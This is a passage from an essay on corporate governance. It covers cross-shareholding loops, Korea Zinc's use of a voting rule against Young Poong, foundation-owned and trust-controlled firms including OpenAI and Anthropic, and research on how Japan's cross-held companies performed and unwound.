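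Korea's ban on new loops in large business groups covers stakes of any size, but it applies only to companies under a common controller, and the twelve companies in Iwai's example have none. A limit on the group's combined stake would cover them, but someone would have to decide which companies belong to the group.

Takeover law already does something similar with its rules on acting in concert. Britain's Takeover Code adds up the shares of people who cooperate, under a formal or informal understanding, to gain or consolidate control of a company. If a purchase brings their combined votes to 30 percent, someone in the group normally has to offer to buy out the other shareholders. The twelve hold far more than that, at 55 percent of each member. But managers, like those of Alder and Birch, can support one another without any agreement, and an unspoken understanding is hard to prove. And although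 a compulsory offer gives outside shareholders a way out, each one who accepts leaves more of the company inside the loop.

Disclosure rules would make the holdings easier to find. In the United States an investor must report a stake of more than 5 percent in a listed company, so a company with exactly 5 percent does not have to report on its own. If the eleven shareholders act together, they count as one holder with 55 percent and must report. Disclosure does not change who holds the votes, so it helps mainly by alerting investors and regulators to the loop.

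Merger control is weaker still. The European Union reviews deals that give one company decisive influence over another, and a 5 percent stake rarely does. American law exempts purchases of up to 10 percent from advance notification if the buyer is a purely passive investor. A buyer that intends to keep the managers in office might not qualify, but a competition authority would still judge the deal by whether it harms competition, and it probably doesn't if the twelve companies are all in different industries.

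### Korea Zinc

In January 2025 the managers of Korea Zinc, a metals company, used the 10 percent rule against Young Poong, its largest shareholder with about 25.4 percent. Young Poong had joined the private equity firm MBK Partners in a fight for control against the chairman, Choi Yun-beom.

Sun Metals Corporation, an Australian company in the Korea Zinc group, bought 10.33 percent of Young Poong the day before a special meeting of Korea Zinc's shareholders. As Jeon (2026) explains in *Young Poong's Votes Blocked through an Australian Affiliate*, the purchase completed a loop of ownership from Korea Zinc through Sun Metals to Young Poong and back. Korea Zinc then announced that Young Poong could not vote its Korea Zinc shares, because a Korea Zinc subsidiary owned more than 10 percent of Young Poong.

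In March 2025 a court suspended some of the meeting's resolutions. Sun Metals Corporation transferred its Young Poong shares to its parent, Sun Metals Holdings, and the managers prepared to use the rule again. On March 27 Young Poong's shareholders approved a dividend in new shares, which cut Sun Metals Holdings' stake to 9.96 percent. Korea Zinc's annual meeting was due to start at nine the next morning but opened about two and a half hours late. Jeon (2026), in *Stake Bought Just Before the Shareholders' Meeting*, reports that Sun Metals Holdings bought another 1,350 Young Poong shares before the meeting, which raised its stake to 10.03 percent. So Young Poong again could not vote its quarter of Korea Zinc.

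Korea's rule is based on the assumption that if a company owns a good part of its shareholder, the shareholder will vote as the company's managers wish. But the rule applies however the shareholder would vote, and Young Poong was trying to remove the managers. The managers themselves can also trigger the rule by spending the company's money. Young Poong and MBK put the amount spent at 57 billion won, according to the news site Insight (2026).

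These limits can decide who controls a company. Jeon (2026) reports in *Ahead in Shares but Struggling for Control* that Young Poong and MBK have 42.1 percent of Korea Zinc and Choi's side has 38.8 percent. If Young Poong's 25.4 percent could not vote, Choi's side would have 52 percent of the remaining votes and its opponents 22 percent.

The courts have disagreed about whether the managers acted lawfully. In April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected Young Poong's request for an injunction allowing it to vote at the March meeting. In July a Seoul court held that blocking the votes at the January meeting had been unlawful and ordered Korea Zinc's chief executive, Park Ki-duk, who had chaired it, to pay Young Poong 100 million won in damages (iNews24, 2026).

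On August 28 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Sun Metals Corporation was not a subsidiary under the 10 percent rule. Lee Hyo-jin (2026) reports in *Supreme Court rules Korea Zinc's SMC-based restriction of Young Poong's voting rights 'unlawful'* that the court saw no error in the finding that this Australian company was not close enough in form to a Korean stock company. The ruling did not affect the March meeting, because the managers had by then moved the shares to Sun Metals Holdings. *Lower Court Ruling on SMC Voting Restriction Upheld* (Hong, 2026) reports that Korea Zinc made the same point, arguing that its present board came from the March meeting.

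On November 12, 2026, the Seoul Central District Court annulled the resolutions of the March meeting, including the election of directors and a cap on the size of the board. The court rejected Young Poong's argument that the conditions for a mutual holding were not met, but ruled that a company may not use the rule to take votes from an existing shareholder in order to defend its managers, as Kim Ju-young (2026) reports in *Korea Zinc Should Cancel Shareholder Resolutions, Court Rules*.

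Korea Zinc is appealing. As Lee Seung-yong (2026) sets out in *Korea Zinc Appeals at Once after Court Setback*, it argues that the rule depends on who owns what, whatever the owner intended. The district court's reading seems better, because on Korea Zinc's reading any company with enough cash could stop a listed corporate shareholder from voting by buying a tenth of it. But the court's reading does make the rule harder to apply, since whoever chairs a meeting has to decide that morning which votes count, and a percentage is much easier to check than a motive.

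The managers have gained a great deal of time, because the November judgment came nearly twenty months after the meeting and is not final. At another meeting, on September 9, 2026, Choi's side won one more board seat and now has 12 of 19 (Park, 2026, *Korea Zinc chairman's camp strengthens board control after winning audit committee seat*). The seat was on the audit committee, so the new 3 percent limit on large shareholders' votes applied. Lawmakers had aimed that limit at controlling families, but here it weakened the challengers, who held more shares. The day after the November judgment, Korea Zinc also won an appeal in a separate case over an issue of new shares (Segye Ilbo, 2026).

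The Fair Trade Commission had still not ruled in early December. Korea's bans on loops cover only domestic companies, but Article 36 of the *Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act* prohibits circumventing them, and the commission was considering whether buying shares through Australia did so.

The dispute shows that low thresholds catch more loops but also let managers cancel a hostile shareholder's votes by buying fewer shares. With a 3 percent threshold, Korea Zinc would have needed less than a third of the Young Poong shares it bought. In Japan it would have needed a quarter of Young Poong, and in Delaware a majority. A rule like France's, which makes the company with the smaller stake sell, would have worked against the managers, because Korea Zinc's side had 10 percent of Young Poong while Young Poong had 25 percent of Korea Zinc.

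## Firms owned by foundations or by no one

None of these limits stops a founder from giving a company's controlling shares to a body that has no owners. Founders have done this for well over a century, mostly in northern Europe, by setting up an industrial foundation, a non-profit body that controls a business. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) lists Rolex, Bosch, Hershey, the Indian Tata group and the shipping company Maersk among the companies controlled by such foundations or similar trusts.

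### How an industrial foundation works

The founder writes a charter stating the foundation's purpose, then gives the foundation shares in the company, normally permanently. The foundation has no shareholders or members, so nobody can buy it, and the people who run it may not keep its profits. Dividends from the company pay for whatever the charter lists, such as medical research, or go back into the business. The foundation's board votes the shares, and in many foundations board members choose their own successors.

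Some charters let outsiders choose who runs the foundation. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects its board, so academics control one of the world's largest brewers. The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889. It owns the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, and the science ministers of two German states head its administration.

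A charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of the capital of the German engineering group Bosch but has no votes. A separate trust partnership has about 93 percent of the votes and practically no claim on the profits.

A small investor cannot outvote a foundation that holds a majority of the votes, just as it cannot outvote a closed loop of shareholdings. But managers control a closed loop, while a foundation-owned company is ultimately controlled by a named board with a written purpose and usually a public supervisor. The company owns no part of the foundation, so its managers have no shares with which to elect that board. In Denmark the supervisor is the Danish Business Authority, which can remove foundation directors for serious breaches of duty, but not for poor commercial judgement.

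The ownership equation also has a solution here, because the foundation stands outside the company it controls.

### How foundation-owned firms perform

According to standard economic theory, these firms should do badly. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in the 1980s that directors who cannot keep any of the profit have little reason to pursue it, and that a non-profit cannot raise money by selling shares. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* adds that no takeover bidder can discipline the managers, and that a foundation with most of its wealth in one company may be unable to spread its risks.

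Most studies have found no such weakness. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in an earlier article also called *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies between 1996 and 1999. They found no significant difference in stock returns or in Tobin's q, which measures a company's market value relative to its assets. The study covered a short period in a small market, and most of the early research covered only the largest foundation-owned companies.

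Schröder and Thomsen made a broader comparison. They looked worldwide for listed companies, other than financial firms and utilities, in which a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20 percent of the votes. They matched the 97 that had enough data with family-owned and investor-owned companies by industry and size, for a total of 296 firms from 2001 to 2020.

The foundation-owned firms earned an average of 12.1 percent a year on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10.0 percent for the others. After adjustments for differences such as size, debt and age, the gap was between 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points. The average Tobin's q was 1.63 for the foundation-owned firms and 1.32 for the rest. After the financial crash of 2008, the foundation-owned firms' q rose by 0.38 relative to that of matched firms, which suggests that investors trusted them more in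 a crisis. They also cut fewer jobs, although that estimate is statistically weak.

Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. The low turnover could reflect patient owners or entrenched managers. The companies' longer survival is also hard to interpret, because a company that nobody can take over may outlast a better one that a rival buys.

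The German evidence is less favourable. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* finds that these firms perform somewhat worse financially than similar family firms. They also finance themselves more conservatively, but their hiring and firing are about the same.

### Successful founders create foundations

All these comparisons have a selection problem. Founders are much more likely to leave a foundation a thriving company than a failing one, so foundation-owned firms could look good because they were already doing well before the foundation owned them.

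Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, and no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. They add that unusually high profits tend to fade, often within about five years, yet the foundation-owned firms showed no lasting decline.

The second reply is better because the first overlooks foundations that stopped being owners. If a foundation's company went bankrupt in 1980, or its board sold the shares in 1990, it had no stake to measure in 2001. A sample of survivors would show a long average holding period whether or not foundations are good owners. Several industrial foundations, including Carlsberg's, also helped pay for the research. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive, which seems right, and do not argue that it is superior.

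### Whether a firm needs someone to collect the profits

The 296 companies are all listed and so have outside shareholders, which means these results don't prove that a firm can do well without human residual claimants. At the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has more than 70 percent of the votes but only a little over a quarter of the shares (Novo Nordisk Foundation 2025). Other investors own the rest. They cannot dismiss the board, but they can sell their shares, and everyone can see their opinion of the managers in the share price.

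Unlisted firms are a closer test of whether profit-seeking owners matter. Schröder and Thomsen also collected data on 369 foundation-owned firms, listed and unlisted. In a matched comparison, the listed firms had a return on assets 3.4 percentage points lower than the unlisted ones. Schröder and Thomsen had predicted the opposite, on the theory that pressure from outside investors keeps managers efficient. Firms owned by charitable foundations also did at least as well as firms owned by foundations that pay money to the founder's family. Both findings count against the idea that a firm needs an owner who personally profits from it.

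Oversight still seems to matter. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found that foundation-owned companies tended to perform better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. They argue that a separate board sees the company's choices roughly as profit-seeking outside owners would. Firms may also choose their degree of separation for reasons related to their performance, so the association does not prove that separation improves performance.

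Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) find it striking, in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, that so many successful companies have long been under the complete control of self-appointing boards. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* likewise suggests that business may need the profit motive less than most economists assume, but rejects converting all companies to foundation ownership. There is therefore fairly good evidence that firms can manage without human residual claimants, but it comes from firms with human overseers who had a legal duty to watch the managers, so it provides very little information about firms without such overseers.

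### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed how quickly such an overseer can act. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was losing customers to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen 51 percent since the start of the year, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).

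The company's board proposed to add a few directors with new skills and keep some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. On October 21 Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two boards could not agree. Seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders, including the chair, Helge Lund, and the vice chair, would not stand for election at a special meeting. The four directors elected by employees stayed.

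On November 14 shareholders elected four new directors, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained, but it had only a 1.79 percent stake and the foundation controlled 77 percent of the votes. The change took 24 days from announcement to vote. Sørensen needed a majority of his foundation's board, whereas Rockefeller had to persuade thousands of other shareholders to remove Stewart from Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929.

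This is strong evidence that a foundation need not be a passive owner. It is harder to say whether it was also a good one. Sørensen had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and had chaired the foundation since 2018, including the years when the company's troubles built up. By chairing both the foundation and the company, he also reduced the distance between them that Hansmann and Thomsen associated with better performance. If he turns out to be a poor chair of the company, only the foundation he leads has the votes to dismiss him. According to the company's report on *Corporate governance*, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were independent after the November meeting, though the company planned to have at least four by March 2026.

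The foundation presented the arrangement as temporary. Sørensen planned to serve for two to three years and told investors that this was not a form of governance "that we want for the future", as BioSpace reported. Shareholders re-elected him in March 2026. Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, told the Danish newspaper Børsen that the affair had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*).

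### Purpose trusts and locked assets

Foundations of this kind are rarer in the United States, where tax law generally stops a private foundation from holding more than a fifth of a company's voting stock. Some American founders have used a purpose trust instead. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse the property. A purpose trust has a stated aim rather than beneficiaries, so its founding document usually names someone to enforce the trust.

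The best-known example is the outdoor clothing company Patagonia. In 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting stock, 2 percent of the shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 percent, which carries no votes, went to a non-profit organisation that spends the dividends on environmental causes. As at Bosch, the people who control the company have no claim on its profits.

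German entrepreneurs and law professors have proposed a new type of company, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (roughly "company with locked assets"), that would not need a foundation or a trust. Its members would be people active in or close to the business. They would hold the votes but could never take out profits or sell their positions for more than they had paid in. When they left, others would replace them on the same terms. Supporters think this would let a founder pass a company to capable successors who could not afford to buy it. Critics ask why a small company should need a lock that later members could never remove, however much the business had changed.

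The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to create the new form. In January 2026 Thomsen and Anne Sanders, one of the law professors behind the proposal, were still pressing for reform in an article. ECGI, a European network of governance researchers, lists their article as *Europe's quiet champions of responsible ownership deserve better law*.

A company with locked assets would be nearly the opposite of a closed loop like Iwai's, because its human members could replace the managers but would have no claim on the profits.

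### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading AI developers have separated control from ordinary ownership in a similar way. People run both companies, and people sit on the bodies that appoint their directors.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the equity and the right to appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time. Formally, this gives it as much power as any Danish foundation has. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect, so the foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves.

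The arrangement also depends on an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure hindered a stock market listing, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its controlling body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust under Delaware law. Anthropic said in 2023 that its board had picked the first five trustees. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

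The trust acts through Class T stock. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its initial public offering, this stock lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives them no share of the profits and no vote on most other matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders is to receive a single share that has no claim on the profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Investors who buy ordinary shares will therefore be unable to elect any director whom both the trustees and the founders oppose.

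A right to appoint a majority of the board is useful only if the trustees exercise it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trust could fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

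Anthropic's 2023 account describes "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the 2026 filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A Danish foundation has no comparable group above it. An override protects the company against trustees who go badly wrong, but it also makes the trust weakest when it disagrees with the founders and employees.

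## How firms performed when cross-holdings protected them

Many Japanese managers protected by cross-shareholdings had no overseer like a foundation's board, so their companies are a better test than foundation-owned ones of what happens when hardly anyone can dismiss the people in charge. If such companies waste capital quickly enough, a closed loop of ownership might be only a temporary problem, because its members would eventually run out of money.

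### What protected managers might do

Economists disagree about what managers do once they are safe from dismissal. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it anyway, because a bigger company brings them higher pay and more prestige. Shareholders cannot stop this spending if they are unable to dismiss the managers.

John Hicks had suggested nearly the opposite in 1935, that the managers of a monopoly might prefer a quiet life. Building a factory, buying a rival or closing a plant is hard work and can make enemies, and a manager with nothing to fear from competitors can avoid all of it. Later economists extended the idea to managers with nothing to fear from shareholders.

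Under other theories, protection should help firms. Managers who could lose their jobs over one failed project have a reason to avoid risky research, even when it is worthwhile on average, so secure managers should take more risks. Companies that own each other's shares may also insure one another by lending to a member in trouble or buying its products. Their profits would then be steadier, but lower in good years, when they would be helping weaker members.

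Low profits alone cannot show which explanation is right, because overspending, idleness and insurance payments all reduce them. Investment is more informative because it should be unusually high if managers overspend or take more risks, and unusually low if they avoid effort.

### Lower but steadier profits

In 1984 the economist Iwao Nakatani found that members of the big Japanese groups earned lower profits and grew more slowly than independent companies, but their results varied less from year to year. He saw this as a kind of mutual insurance. Shareholders have little use for it, since they can reduce their risk by owning shares in many companies, but it is worth more to managers and employees, who depend on a single company.

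In a 1998 study, David Weinstein and Yishay Yafeh put more emphasis on the role of the banks. Using data for 1977 to 1986, they found that companies close to a main bank could borrow more easily but paid more for their capital, and were no more profitable and grew no faster than other companies. The banks apparently kept most of the benefit. They also seemed to discourage risky projects, as lenders have reason to do.

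If this explanation is right, some of the missing profit went to the banks. A company that owes $50 million and pays one percentage point above the market rate gives its bank an extra $500,000 a year, which reduces its profit even if its factories are just as efficient.

Frank Lichtenberg and George Pushner avoided this problem in 1994 by measuring productivity, the output a company gets from its workers and equipment. Among Japanese manufacturers between 1976 and 1989, productivity was higher where financial institutions owned more of the shares and lower where other companies owned more. They concluded that banks monitored managers, while corporate shareholders protected them. The favourable result for banks is less certain, because Randall Morck, Masao Nakamura and Anil Shivdasani later found, using 1986 data, that companies were worth less when their main bank owned more of their shares.

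The best evidence for a benefit comes from Takeo Hoshi, Anil Kashyap and David Scharfstein, who found in 1991 that when cash was short, companies with weak ties to a bank cut investment much more than companies with close ties. A company that can keep investing through a bad year doesn't have to abandon good projects. But Weinstein and Yafeh's results suggest that banks charged heavily for this support.

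Both Nakatani and Hoshi's team relied on the kind of group membership lists that Miwa and Ramseyer attacked. Group members had a main bank as well as friendly shareholders, so it is hard to tell which of the two affected their performance.

### The quiet life

A later study, *Enjoying the Quiet Life* (Ikeda, Inoue and Watanabe, 2017), used actual shareholdings for companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2004 to 2014. Companies with more of their shares in cross-shareholdings invested less and restructured less. This fits Hicks's prediction and contradicts the idea that secure managers take more risks.

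The figures are in the slides for a 2018 talk on the study by Inoue, Ikeda and Watanabe (2018). They cover 24,506 company-years in the exchange's First Section, then its top tier. On average, cross-shareholders held 7.9 percent of a company and other stable shareholders held 27 percent. After adjustments for size, debt, profitability and similar differences, another 10 percentage points of cross-shareholding went with the following reductions in yearly spending:

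| Type of spending | Reduction, as a share of the company's assets |
|---|---|
| Plant and equipment | 0.16 to 0.22% |
| Acquisitions | 0.11 to 0.15% |
| Research and development | 0.05 to 0.15% |

Companies spent about 7 percent of their assets a year on all three, so the reductions add up to roughly 5 to 7 percent of normal investment.

The protected managers were also less likely to sell a subsidiary or close a line of business. Low investment can be sensible in a country with a shrinking workforce, but a manager who invested little for that reason should also have been getting rid of businesses with no future.

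Muramiya and Takada (2015), in *Cross-Shareholdings and Information Environment*, tried to distinguish idle managers from dishonest ones. Managers who take a company's money for themselves have to hide it, so their accounts should be less reliable. Muramiya and Takada found that Japanese companies with more cross-shareholdings reported more reliable earnings, but had a lower market value relative to their assets and a lower return on the assets used in the business. Managers who wanted a quiet life apparently didn't manipulate the accounts. The test isn't conclusive, because a company with a steady business may have predictable accounts whoever runs it.

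Inoue and colleagues estimate that the link between cross-shareholdings and low capital spending disappears once institutional investors own about a quarter of the company, even if it has no independent directors and its managers have no shares or options. Giving managers shares or options seems to have helped much less. They suggest that Japanese managers may care more about a quiet life than about money.

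### Whether weak firms seek protection

Poor performance could also be a cause of cross-holding rather than a result. A president who expects poor results has the most reason to look for friendly shareholders. And when Japanese banks began selling their shares in the late 1990s, they may have sold the highest-priced ones first, which left the weaker companies cross-held. In either case, protected firms would show worse results even if protection had no effect.

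The median yearly change in cross-shareholdings was zero in Inoue and colleagues' data, which makes it hard to study what happens when a company's cross-shareholdings change. Their main results therefore largely compare different companies with one another.

The researchers therefore paired each company in the most cross-held third with a company from the other two thirds that was similar in size, cash, debt, profitability and market value. The protected companies invested 6.0 percent of their assets a year and the matched ones 6.6 percent. More than half of the gap was in research and development. Median spending on plant and equipment was almost the same, at 3.01 and 3.04 percent. The typical protected company also had steadier profits, as Nakatani had found two decades before the period began. Matching can't account for differences that researchers can't measure, such as a president's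 private expectation of trouble.

Inoue and colleagues also used a company's age to predict its cross-shareholdings, since most of these date from the last century. The estimated effect on capital spending is almost ten times as large with this method as in the simplest comparison, which is a reason to distrust the estimate. The method works only if age affects investment only through cross-shareholdings, but old companies may well invest less because their industries have matured.

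The best natural experiment comes from the United States, where many states passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder. Most of the companies affected had not chosen the protection. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2003 that once a law covered them, companies built fewer plants, closed fewer old ones, paid higher wages and performed worse. This is good evidence that protection itself changes how managers behave. It doesn't show how large the effect was in Japan, where friendly shareholders protected managers, rather than a law.

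### Japan's governance reforms as a test

In 2015 Japan introduced a Corporate Governance Code under which listed companies are expected to justify the shares they hold in business partners, or explain why they won't. If cross-shareholdings were hurting companies' performance, selling them should improve it.

Selling cross-shareholdings has not clearly improved firms' performance in Japan so far. Miyajima and Saito (2023), in *The Impact of Corporate Governance Reforms on Cross-shareholdings in Japan*, tracked holdings from 2010 to 2019. Firms sold far more of them after Japan's corporate governance code took effect, but the study found no clear evidence that the sellers performed better afterwards. The sellers mostly used the money to buy back their own shares. Jidinger and Miyajima (2020), in *Does Regulation Matter?*, looked at 200 companies with especially large holdings. Those that sold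 raised their dividends and held more cash, but did not spend more on equipment, research or acquisitions.

These results are weaker evidence about protection than they seem, because the studies follow the company that sold the shares. If Alder sells its Birch shares, Alder receives the cash, but Birch's managers lose a loyal shareholder. Alder's managers are as safe as before unless Birch sells too. The studies therefore mainly test whether Alder had a good use for the money. Researchers would need to follow Birch, the company whose shares were sold, to learn whether protection hurts performance.

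In *Overview of the Evolution of Corporate Governance*, Arikawa, Miyajima and Saito (2025) made a broader comparison, using non-financial companies in the First Section from 2000 to 2018. Profitability rose from 2013 because profit margins widened, but they found no clear evidence that the reforms caused this. Payments to shareholders rose by about 0.7 percent of equity a year, while investment did not rise. The economy also improved in these years, and comparing all companies before and after a single date cannot separate its effects from those of the reforms.

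The most favourable result comes from Kawatani's *Did Japan's Corporate Governance Reform Work?*, which found that return on equity rose at 54 companies after independent directors became a majority of the board. Kawatani left out companies already earning 15 percent or more and did not compare the rest with companies whose boards stayed the same, so part of the rise may be an ordinary recovery from poor years. The study also concerns boards, which can change even if the friendly shareholders stay.

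In a 2026 report for the OECD, Sicari and Yoshioka put the average return on equity of listed Japanese companies at about 9 percent, compared with about 18 percent in the United States. They listed lower profitability among the possible effects of cross-shareholdings. Cross-shareholdings can hardly explain much of the gap, since by Jidinger and Miyajima's figures they had already fallen to about 9 percent of the shares on the Tokyo exchange by the mid-2000s. Arikawa and colleagues attribute part of the weak performance to an employment system that makes it difficult to cut staff, and return on equity also depends on how much a company borrows.

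### Moving value around Korean groups

Outside shareholders in a Korean group also risk losing money through what economists call tunnelling, in which the family moves money from one company to another for its own gain. In the invented group of A, B and C, the family has a claim on 14 percent of A's own assets and 5 percent of C's. Suppose C buys a building from A for $100 million more than it is worth. The family loses about $5 million through C but gains about $14 million through A. Outside shareholders as a whole lose about $9 million, although the group is no poorer.

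In a 2002 paper, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin-Mo Kim studied mergers by Korean companies between 1981 and 1997. When a company in a family group bought another company, the buyer's share price fell on average. The other companies in the group became more valuable, so the controlling family usually gained overall. The researchers measured the change in each company's share price when the merger was announced, so whether the company was already weak has little effect on the results.

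Sung Wook Joh's 2003 study of 5,829 Korean companies from 1993 to 1997 suggests that some of the value was lost altogether. Companies were less profitable when the gap between the controlling owner's voting power and financial stake was larger, and groups often wasted the money they moved between companies.

Heitor Almeida and three co-authors disputed part of this explanation in 2011, using ownership data from after the crisis. They found that families tended to buy more profitable businesses directly and to use established group companies to buy less profitable ones. A company low in the chain could therefore have poor profits because the family had placed a weaker business there, even if nobody had taken money from it. Outside shareholders in the established companies higher up the chain still lost out. Those companies traded at a discount, apparently because investors expected them to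 make more bad acquisitions.

The Korean results don't carry over easily to an ownership loop with no controlling family. Managers who own no shares gain nothing when C overpays A, unless they find some other way to take the money.

### Whether the cost could close a company

In the best-matched Japanese comparison, firms protected by cross-shareholdings invested less, by about 0.6 percent of assets a year. The effect on profits is less certain. Muramiya and Takada found lower returns, but in Inoue and colleagues' sample the correlation between cross-shareholdings and return on assets was only −0.02.

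A cost of this size would not normally ruin a company. The average company in that sample earned 5.5 percent on its assets, so it would still have made money if protection had lowered that return by a full percentage point. If its assets grew half a percentage point a year more slowly than those of a rival that started at the same size, it would be about a tenth smaller after twenty years.

The caution that holds these companies back also helps them survive. Arikawa and colleagues report that by the 2010s about 56 percent of First Section companies had no net debt, and a company with more cash than debt is very hard to bankrupt. By contrast, the Korean groups that collapsed around the 1997 crisis, including Daewoo in 1999, had borrowed heavily.

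All of these figures come from firms that were only partly protected. Cross-shareholdings make up 55 percent of each of Iwai's twelve companies, compared with 8 percent of the average Japanese company that Inoue and colleagues studied. If their estimates still held at 55 percent, which is a guess, investment would fall by another 1.5 to 2.4 percent of assets, or between a fifth and a third of the usual amount. A company that invested so little might fail to replace its worn-out equipment and slowly shrink, but it could take decades to disappear.

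Most of Japan's cross-held companies stayed in business, but their networks of shareholdings did not last as well. The banks' losses on those shares contributed more to this than any failure of the protected companies to compete.

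## Why the Japanese and German networks came apart

Japanese managers lost many of their friendly shareholders when they seemed to need them most. Share prices had collapsed, which made companies cheap to buy, and foreign investors' share of the market grew from 4.7 percent in 1990 to 18.8 percent in 2000. Yet stable shareholders' holdings fell from 45 percent of the market's value in the early 1990s to 27.1 percent in 2002, according to *The Unwinding of Cross-shareholding in Japan* (Miyajima and Kuroki, 2006).

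Part of the explanation is that Alder's stake in Birch protects Birch's managers, but Alder bears the loss when Birch's shares fall. Alder's managers may accept a small loss because they want Birch's business, or because they fear that Birch would sell its Alder shares in return. If the loss is large enough, they are better off selling, even at some risk to their own jobs.

### Falling share prices and failing banks

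Bank shares did better than the market between 1965 and 1974, when many companies were building up their holdings. They began to do much worse in 1995, as several small lenders failed. By February 1999 they had lost 46 percent of their March 1995 value, compared with 14 percent for the Tokyo market as a whole.

Few companies sold their cross-held shares in 1995 or 1996. Hokkaido Takushoku Bank collapsed in November 1997, and the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan in October 1998. In 1999 companies reduced their stakes in more than a fifth of the cases in which they held a bank's shares. New accounting rules added to the pressure to sell by making companies report shareholdings at market value, which exposed losses in their accounts. Kuroki, in *The Present Status of Unwinding of Cross-Shareholding*, expected this change to encourage sales, but warned that the link between the weak market and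 the sales was not always clear. A weak market can lead companies to sell, but heavy selling also pushes prices down.

The banks were in more danger than the companies. International rules require a bank to have enough capital to support its lending, and part of the Japanese banks' capital depended on the value of the shares they held. In 1999 these shares were worth almost twice the banks' core capital. If a bank has core capital of 100 and shares worth 200, a 10 percent fall in share prices causes a pre-tax loss of 20, a fifth of its core capital. It then has to raise more capital or lend less. Banks bought more shares than they sold from 1991 to 1996, then sold heavily.

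In September 2001 Japan passed a law limiting a bank's shareholdings to the amount of its core capital. The major banks held one and a half times that amount and had to sell about 10 trillion yen's worth. To stop the sales from depressing the market, the government had the Banks' Shareholdings Purchase Corporation buy shares from the banks and resell them gradually. It had bought about 3.6 trillion yen of shares and funds by November 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Stop Buying Banks’ Cross-Shareholdings* (2025), and the government planned to let the purchases end in March 2026. These purchases helped friendly shareholders sell their stakes, whereas the similar rescue in the 1960s had let managers place their companies' shares with such shareholders.

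### Which holdings survived

Miyajima and Kuroki followed the shareholdings between 14 banks and 1,087 companies from 1995. Companies tended to keep a bank's shares if they depended on it for loans or if it was a large shareholder in them. Small companies and those with relatively few stable shareholders, which were the easiest to take over, also tended to keep their bank shares. Fear of a takeover was therefore still a reason to keep cross-shareholdings, but mainly for companies that felt vulnerable to one. Companies with a bond rating of at least BBB, which they needed to borrow from bond investors, were more likely to sell, though only by 1.4 percentage points.

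The banks, by contrast, tended from 1999 to sell shares that were easy to sell and highly valued, while keeping those of their long-standing borrowers. They seem to have feared that investors would take the sale of a struggling borrower's shares as a sign of trouble. Miyajima and Kuroki call this a perverse incentive, because the banks ended up with worse investments and weak companies kept their protection. The pattern also supports the suspicion that cross-held companies had poor results partly because banks had sold their shares in stronger companies and kept those in weaker ones.

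The same data can be used to test the unspoken bargain between companies like Alder and Birch. Banks reduced their holding in a company in 2,728 cases. In 718 of these, the company sold some of its shares in the bank in the same year, and in 440 it had done so the year before. After the banking crisis began, a bank was more likely to sell if the company had sold the previous year, which looks like retaliation. Miyajima and Kuroki interpret sales in the same year as agreed between the two sides, though some may have been coincidences, since a crisis gives both sides a reason to sell. Fear of retaliation helps keep a loop intact only until one member sells, after which retaliation speeds up its breakup.

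### Reform, the stock exchange and activist investors

The later Japanese sales happened under nearly opposite conditions, with healthier banks and rising share prices. Miyajima and Saito found that sales jumped after the 2015 governance code. In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange also pressed companies whose shares traded for less than the book value of their assets after debts to explain how they would improve. Selling cross-shareholdings was an obvious answer.

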